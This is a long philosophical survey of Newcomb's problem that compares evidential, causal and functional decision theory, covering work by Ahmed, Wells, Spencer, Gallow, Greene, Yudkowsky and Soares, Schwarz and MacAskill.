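Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tried a different approach. He used an example from the free will debate that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama. He has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern which always appears a few seconds before a decision to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will intervene and make Jones vote for Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

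Ahmed then changes the buttons so that the first pays Jones $1,000 and the second pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that always precedes pressing the second button, Black adds $1,000,000, whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing the second button is one-boxing. Jones presses the first and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones cannot complain that he never had a chance of the million, because he had an opportunity to press the second button and Black had made sure that nobody could press it without getting the million.

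A causal decision theorist can reply that the pattern was absent, so Jones would have got nothing by pressing the second button. But in the same sense, Jones could have voted for McCain in the original story, since Black would not have intervened. Ahmed accepts that the reply is consistent. He concludes only that nobody can both deny that Jones had the opportunity to vote for McCain and excuse two-boxers for lack of opportunity. This matters to two-boxers who rely on Frankfurt's examples, but others can accept it without giving up much.

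### A game in which evidentialists do worse

Wells also tries to turn the argument against EDT, with a game in which a fair coin gives everyone the same chances. A box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take it for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has already predicted which she will do, and has set a light:

| | Predictor expected her to take it free | Predictor expected her to pay |
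|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Light on or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | Light on or off, by coin toss | Light off |

She can look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without seeing it.

Suppose she follows EDT, thinks the predictor is perfect, and sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected it, and with the light on that means the box holds the cheque, so she gains $3,000 for certain. If she takes it free, there is a one in three chance of the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667. So she pays for the box. If the light is off, she also pays, because taking the box free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying for it has an expected loss of about $3,667.

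Before she looks, she can tell that this is a bad policy, because paying for the box loses $2,000 on average and taking it free gains $1,000. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells says "goodbye to evidential decision theory".

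The evidentialist would do just as well as the causalist if she could bind herself in advance to look and then take the box free. Wells replies that the causalist cannot bind herself either, and doesn't need to. Ahmed answered in 2020 that the two players are in different situations when they decide about the fee, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson points out that one-boxers and two-boxers also expect different things of themselves, and so expect to find different things in the opaque box. If such a difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it seems to make the original comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers unfair too.

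### Frustrating Boxes

Spencer's review describes a choice in which causal decision theorists cannot blame unequal opportunities for ending up poorer. In Frustrating Boxes, the agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one of the boxes. If the predictor expected her to take a box, the money is in the other one. If the predictor expected her to take the envelope, the box was chosen by a fair coin flip.

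Under CDT, an agent who thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box values each box at $50, so she must not take the $40 envelope. The same is true whatever probabilities she assigns, because the CDT values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. But people who take a box nearly always get nothing. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, they average $10, while people who take the envelope always get $40, and so EDT recommends the envelope.

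In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers could say that they had less money in front of them. Here everybody faces $40 in the envelope, $100 in one box and nothing in the other. Everybody could have got the $100 by taking the right box, and everybody has the same E-opportunities. The envelope-takers are richer by either of Ahmed's standards. The coin matters because in an earlier version by Spencer and Wells, the predictor put $50 in each box after predicting the envelope, so envelope-takers never had an opportunity to get $100.

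Spencer and Wells think commuters can face a similar situation. Two highways lead home, one slightly faster than the ferry and the other far slower, and the faster highway varies from day to day. A commuter who expects others to think as she does should expect whichever highway she takes to be the slow one. The ferry then looks sensible, even though one of the highways would certainly be faster.

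This pair are two-boxers, so they need a reason to follow CDT in Newcomb's problem but not here. They say CDT can guide a choice only if the agent can know both what she will do and that it has the highest CDT value. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can know both, but here an agent who becomes sure she will take box A also becomes confident that the money is in B, so she can no longer think A is best.

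Spencer and Wells use a related case to argue against causal dominance itself. The agent presses a white or a black button, and a predictor has put $100 in the box connected to the button it did not expect her to press. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor is right about 90% of right-handed presses but only half of left-handed ones. Whichever button she presses, and wherever the money is, she gets $5 more by using her right hand. Yet agents who use their right hand average $15 and those who use their left average $50, although the same $105 is available to everyone. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent should use her left hand. If they are right, two-boxers cannot rely on causal dominance alone.

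### Joyce's defence and the two vials

Joyce defends CDT against objections based on choices of this kind. In his chapter, he argues that a rational agent must deliberate until her beliefs and inclinations reach an equilibrium, and that CDT never gives bad advice to an agent who has done so.

Gallow tests this with a case in which you must drink one of two vials, one of water and one of deadly poison. An evil genius put the poison in the vial she expected you to choose, and she is right 60% of the time. For a trivial sum, you can let a coin choose for you. She cannot predict how the coin will land, and if she expected you to use it, she placed the poison by tossing a coin of her own. Most people would pay to use the coin, because it reduces their chance of drinking poison from 60% to 50%.

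CDT forbids paying for the coin. As you lean towards the left vial, you become more confident that it is poisoned, so the right vial looks better, and the reverse happens when you lean right. On Joyce's account, you should deliberate until you are equally likely to take either. Each vial then seems 50% likely to be poisoned, so taking one is no worse than using the coin, which costs money. At that point, you should irrevocably *pick* a vial. Joyce uses "picking" to mean selecting among equally good options without responding any longer to differences in their value, and he calls it "inherently arational". It has to be, because if you kept weighing the options you would change your mind again.

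Joyce thinks we are tempted to pay because we confuse this choice with another, in which you first decide whether to use the coin and, if you refuse, pick a vial later. CDT does recommend the coin in that case, because your later pick would be a consequence of refusing it, and you know that your picks have a 60% chance of killing you.

Gallow, a self-described lapsed causal decision theorist, wanted this defence to succeed but could not see why the two choices should differ just because the picking would start immediately in one and after a separate decision in the other. In both, rational deliberation can either allow or prevent a later act of picking, and you tend to pick the poison. Joyce can correctly reply that *picking* is not one of your options in the one-stage choice, since your options are left, right and the coin. But you still know before you pick that you will probably drink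 poison and that a trivial payment would lower the risk. The distinction between one stage and two does not explain why you should ignore this.

In *Epistemic Time Bias in Newcomb's Problem* (2018), Fusco treats the causal decision theorist's mixed feelings about the extra $1,000 as a form of time bias. Spencer reports that Fusco finds time bias in both EDT and CDT, so time bias alone would not be a reason to prefer EDT.

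Stalnaker's chapter examines the causal structure of game theory and how it might help with unstable choices. Game theory is relevant because Frustrating Boxes resembles a game in which one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which. Any fixed choice fails against an opponent who foresees it, so game theorists usually recommend choosing at random. Spencer and Wells rule this out in their version by supposing that the agent cannot randomise, or that the predictor severely punishes anyone who does.

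### Wealth and wealth creation

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a later attempt to say what success does show, written as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe first tries, as Wells does, to give everybody the same opportunities, by asking how other choices would have done in the circumstances she can expect to face.

Chloe's test fails in a game with a black door and a white door. There is $100 behind whichever door the predictor did not expect the player to open, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. People who open either door average $20, but in the same circumstances the other door would have given them an average of $80. By Chloe's test, both choices are therefore wrong. She next tries assuming that she opens each door half the time and that nobody can predict which, but Erica objects that the predictor can.

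Chloe finally stops trying to equalise opportunities and instead measures how much each choice adds compared with what the alternative would have brought. Inheriting a fortune doesn't make someone a wise investor, and one-boxers have in effect inherited theirs. By this measure, two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. In the case with the doors, each door loses $60 on average, so either is permissible.

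The measure has an uncomfortable result in another game. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X average $10, which is $10 less than Y would have given them. People who take Y get $20, which is $70 less than X would have given them on average. Chloe must therefore take X, and on average she ends up poorer than Erica, who takes Y. Chloe accepts this because she thinks rationality shows in the wealth people create, not in the wealth they have. Erica thinks this answer is silly, and it does give up much of the connection between rationality and riches that Chloe wanted to keep.

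Weatherson uses the same theory to argue that followers of EDT should stop appealing to riches too. He chooses one particular theory because "CDT" now covers several, which all recommend two-boxing but disagree about choices where the best option depends on the prediction. In his game, a player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has not seen the coin, but has predicted the player's plan, then guesses how it landed. The player's points are:

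| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everybody should say "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down". The demon will have foreseen this plan and will guess tails, so the player gets 44 points. If a player planned to say "up" either way, the demon would have to guess at random, and the player would average 34 after tails. So followers of EDT get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

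Gallow's theory recommends "up" after tails because saying "up" earns 12 points more than saying "down" if the demon expected "up", and only 4 points less if the demon expected "down". Followers of this theory therefore say "up" every time, so the demon learns nothing. They average 127 points, mostly because the demon sometimes guesses tails when the coin has landed heads.

Followers of CDT owe this success to the 400 points, which play no part in the only decision where the theories differ. If the 400 were replaced with any positive number below 60, followers of EDT would do better on average, although neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson concludes that average riches show which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game, which is a different question from which act is best once the coin has landed. His objection does not apply to philosophers who think the first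 question is the one that matters. For example, in *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) judges theories by their success but denies that the riches of one-boxers vindicate EDT.

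## Boxes with visible contents, and functional decision theory

Greene objects to EDT on the grounds that its followers stop getting rich once both boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Gibbard and Harper, who helped to develop CDT, had already discussed this version. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a precise form of it, taken from Gary Drescher, in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

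Suppose the agent sees the million. Under both CDT and EDT she takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. If the box were opaque, her choice would be evidence under EDT about whether it held the million, but when she can see the money, leaving the $1,000 behind cannot make her any surer that it is there. A good predictor will have foreseen that she would take both boxes and left the second box empty. Followers of both theories therefore usually see an empty box and get $1,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 usually see a million and take it.

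Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, much as they pay to avoid seeing the light in Wells's game. Still, most philosophers think someone who can see both prizes should take both. According to Greene, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who disagree "insane", but Greene thinks those people are answering a different question.

### Testing acts and testing theories

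Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who varies the medicine and observes the disease. Decision theorists also have to decide what to vary, although their trials are only thought experiments.

To compare acts, we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, because the act does not affect them. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more than taking one. To compare decision theories, we have to start earlier, when the agent can adopt a theory, so that we include any effect of the theory on the prediction. Agents with a theory that recommends taking one box then end up far richer on average. Both results hold whether or not the agent can see inside the boxes.

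Both trials measure causal effects, and their results do not conflict. Greene concludes that someone who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing if they test decision theories rather than individual acts. Followers of EDT take one box if the second box is opaque and both if it is transparent. Getting that pattern would require comparing acts while letting the prediction vary with them, which measures a correlation rather than a causal effect.

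Greene prefers to test theories because he finds it odd to think of rationality as a handicap. He thinks that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. Lewis had said that the predictor reserves the riches for the irrational, but Greene answers that she rewards people she expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. But he excludes trials that reward or punish people for holding a particular theory. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who took a flu drug would not count against the drug.

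Testing theories does not always favour EDT's advice. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the agent's theory affects the gene, so the test favours smoking.

Chrisoula Andreou's chapter in Ahmed's volume, "Newcomb's Problem, Rationality, and Restraint", also considers whether we should judge choices one at a time. She asks whether it can be rational to knowingly choose the worst available option. Leaving behind $1,000 that one can see is such a choice, and if it is ever rational, it must be because of something beyond the single choice, such as a plan or a way of deciding.

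### Following a plan from before the prediction

Greene next looks for a theory that would do well in his trials. David Gauthier proposed in the 1980s that an agent should carry out a plan if adopting it at some earlier time would have maximised expected utility. The best plan is to take one box if the agent adopts it before the prediction and both boxes if the agent adopts it afterwards, but Gauthier did not say which earlier time counts.

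In Edward McClennen's theory, the relevant time is when the agent actually made a resolution. But people in Newcomb's problem usually learn of the prediction only when they face the boxes, so they have had no chance to make one. Greene cites Andreou's earlier work for the general point that rules requiring a real commitment sometimes do worse than rules requiring only a hypothetical one.

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) uses a hypothetical commitment. An agent should follow the strategy that she would have chosen from her initial probabilities, before she had any evidence at all. The strategy covers every decision she could face. Write Pr₀ for her initial probabilities and W for a complete way the world could be:

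Cohesive value of a strategy = sum over all W of Pr₀(W, supposing the strategy) × V(W)

Meacham leaves open whether to read "supposing" causally or evidentially. Greene argues for the causal reading, since the evidential one would imply that people in the lesion case should not smoke. But on the causal reading, a one-boxing strategy helps only an agent who adopts it before the prediction.

Suppose the predictor acted at noon on 1 July 2017, and let q be the agent's initial probability that she is located before that time. If she is, and the predictor is nearly perfect, a one-boxing strategy gets her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If she is not, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is the better strategy only if q is above 0.001. If the large prize were $10,000 instead, q would have to be above 0.1.

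Greene doubts that q has any definite value. Someone stripped of all her evidence has no idea what the date is, so it is hard to say what probability she should give to its being before noon on a certain day in 2017. Even if q had a definite value, the advice would change with the date of the prediction, although people with a one-boxing theory would get rich just as reliably whatever the date. Greene says that functional decision theory (FDT) "might" solve this problem, because it does not focus on time or causation.

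### How functional decision theory works

Yudkowsky and Soares, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and outputs an act. They think she should ask which output of this function would have the best results, rather than which act would.

The question matters when something else computes or models the same function. Two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If that sum had a different answer, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Causal dependence is one kind of it, but coincidence is not. For example, if two calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green one would not change the colour of the other.

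A good predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the prediction and the act are like the two displays. An agent who follows FDT therefore supposes that the prediction would change with her decision, without believing that she is sending a signal into the past. In the smoking lesion problem, the gene does not model anybody's reasoning, so she supposes that her risk of cancer would be the same whether or not she smoked, and she smokes.

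Write "do" for an intervention of the kind Stern discusses, E for expected value, a for the act under consideration and x for what the agent has observed:

CDT value of a = E(V | do(act = a), x)

FDT value of a = E(V | do(the function's output for x = a))

A CDT agent treats x as settled and works out what her act would add. An FDT agent uses x only to identify which output she is deciding on, and does not hold it fixed when she compares the alternatives.

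With an opaque box, the FDT values are the same as the EDT values, so FDT recommends one-boxing. When the contents are visible, the two theories' recommendations differ. An agent who sees the million compares two outputs for that situation. Assume that she would take the $1,000 if she saw an empty box.

| Output on seeing the million | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | FDT value |
|---|---|---|---|
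| Take one box | Sees the million and gets $1,000,000 | Sees an empty box and gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Sees an empty box and gets $1,000 | Sees the million and gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

So FDT tells her to leave the $1,000. She is looking at a million dollars, yet she rejects two-boxing because of what would probably happen if she saw an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this is odd but say it works.

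They support it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if she believes that you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Once you are safe, you have no reason to pay under either CDT or EDT, so she does not believe your promise and leaves you there. Many people think you should pay, although the payoffs match those of the visible boxes, with rescue in place of the million. But most people care about keeping promises to someone who saved their life, which makes the comparison less helpful. If you care enough about that, paying is rational under CDT as well.

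Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to one-box if somebody warned them in time. Unlike McClennen's agents, followers of FDT need no warning, because they act as they would have bound themselves to act. The date of the prediction doesn't matter either, provided that the prediction came from an accurate model of the agent.

Greene sets aside predictions made before the agent was born, since her decision theory could not have influenced them. He thinks a trial with such a prediction would test whatever produced the agent, not how well she decides. Under FDT, she should still one-box in these cases.

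### Blackmail and parenthood

Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz published part of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he also explained why he thinks the theory is false.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail. In a version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. People who would pay always lose $1,000. People who would refuse lose $1,000,000, but only when she wrongly expects them to pay. If that happens nine times in 10,000, they lose $900 on average, so under functional decision theory a victim should refuse even after the program has started. Schwarz reduces the demand to $1 and supposes that the victim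 will never face blackmail again. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, because the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

He also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, followers of CDT lose less, and among people already looking at the million, they get $1,000 more. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count how often people get into each situation. This is Greene's distinction between testing acts and testing theories, and we cannot tell from the results alone which test measures rationality.

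Schwarz's most original case has no predictor. Suppose I am deciding whether to have children, and I know that they would make my life miserable. My father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably have had none, and I would not exist. I would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT tells me to have children. Followers of CDT stay childless and are happier.

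This is a better objection than the blackmail case. A blackmailer responds to what her victim is like, so being someone who refuses has a benefit. But my father was not responding to anything about me, and I would exist whichever theory I followed. Greene's restriction avoids the result, since my theory could not have influenced a decision made before I was born. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot use that restriction without giving up FDT's indifference to time.

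Schwarz thinks a simpler way to design people who resist blackmail is to give them enough pride that refusing becomes the better choice even under CDT. They would still take both visible boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect computer programs to face similar problems often, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people.

### Supposing the impossible

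A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's function gives "one box", then to suppose that it gives "both boxes" is to suppose something impossible, like a different answer to 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. Their formula needs a diagram of what depends on the function, and they say that how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They take some comfort from the fact that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

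Schwarz answers that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, the second box would be both full and empty if FDT gave a different output. He asks why the agent should not suppose instead that she is *the kind of person* who takes both boxes, which is false but possible. Barnett's Oxford student thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, takes a related approach. It keeps the causal relations of CDT but uses them to evaluate policies instead of single acts.

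In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the gap affects even the original problem. A predictor may know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. She can beat chance with that information, but she isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. The appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions. Also, if we imagine a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, a tiny change somewhere in the series would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

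MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function something computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same there as here, and the same function if it means the opposite, but nothing inside the machines determines which it means.

### The bomb

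MacAskill's best-known case has two open boxes. If you take the left box, which contains a bomb, you will burn slowly to death. Taking the empty right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because a simulation of you took the right one, and left a note explaining this. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice will not affect anyone else or any future prediction.

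According to FDT, you should take the left box. People who would take it even on seeing the bomb almost never see one, and they save $100. Judged in advance, their policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, which is $100 multiplied by a trillion trillion. But you have already seen the bomb, and MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, people who are certain of the outcome of every option should choose the best outcome. FDT violates this requirement.

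In a reply to the critique, Abram Demski defends the advice with updateless decision theory, a related theory that ranks policies using the probabilities an agent had before observing anything. Demski argues that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it. Once we include all the people who never see a bomb, taking the left box is the best policy. This answers the charge that the policy does badly on average, but it does not explain why someone who knows she is the one exception should die for the sake of the average. Most people will side with MacAskill here.

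MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge acts and characters separately. It may be best to become a person who cooperates, keeps promises and resists blackmail, even if some of that person's acts are not the best available. He can accept the results of both of Greene's trials without treating either result as settling what the other trial tests. This keeps much of FDT's appeal and requires no impossible suppositions. But a person with the best character will sometimes act irrationally, and Greene would see that as treating rationality as a handicap again.

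### FDT after 2018, and its place in the volume

FDT eventually appeared in a leading philosophy journal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), in *The Journal of Philosophy*, defends it with new counterexamples to both EDT and CDT, including one in which the best act is causally dominated. The title refers to an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death already has an appointment with him. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, Death perfectly predicts where the man will go, and fleeing costs the equivalent of $1,000. FDT recommends staying, since he will die either way. Under CDT he has no stable choice, as with the two vials. Greene's test of theories also favours staying.

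The dispute has continued mostly online. Posts that link to MacAskill's critique include *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025), *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) and *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (July 2026).

FDT was still unpublished when Ahmed's volume came out. Greene gives it one sentence and a footnote, and in his acknowledgements he thanks Soares and Levinstein for comments. The volume's bibliography lists the FDT paper and "Cheating Death in Damascus" as manuscripts. It also lists a 2010 forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, which represents the decision-maker as a computation that can be correlated with others and on that basis recommends one-boxing and mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

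Greene's own reference list does not include the 2010 work, so the citation may come from another contributor or from Ahmed. The shared bibliography does not show who cited it or whether the introduction mentions either theory. Neither academic review of the volume discusses FDT.
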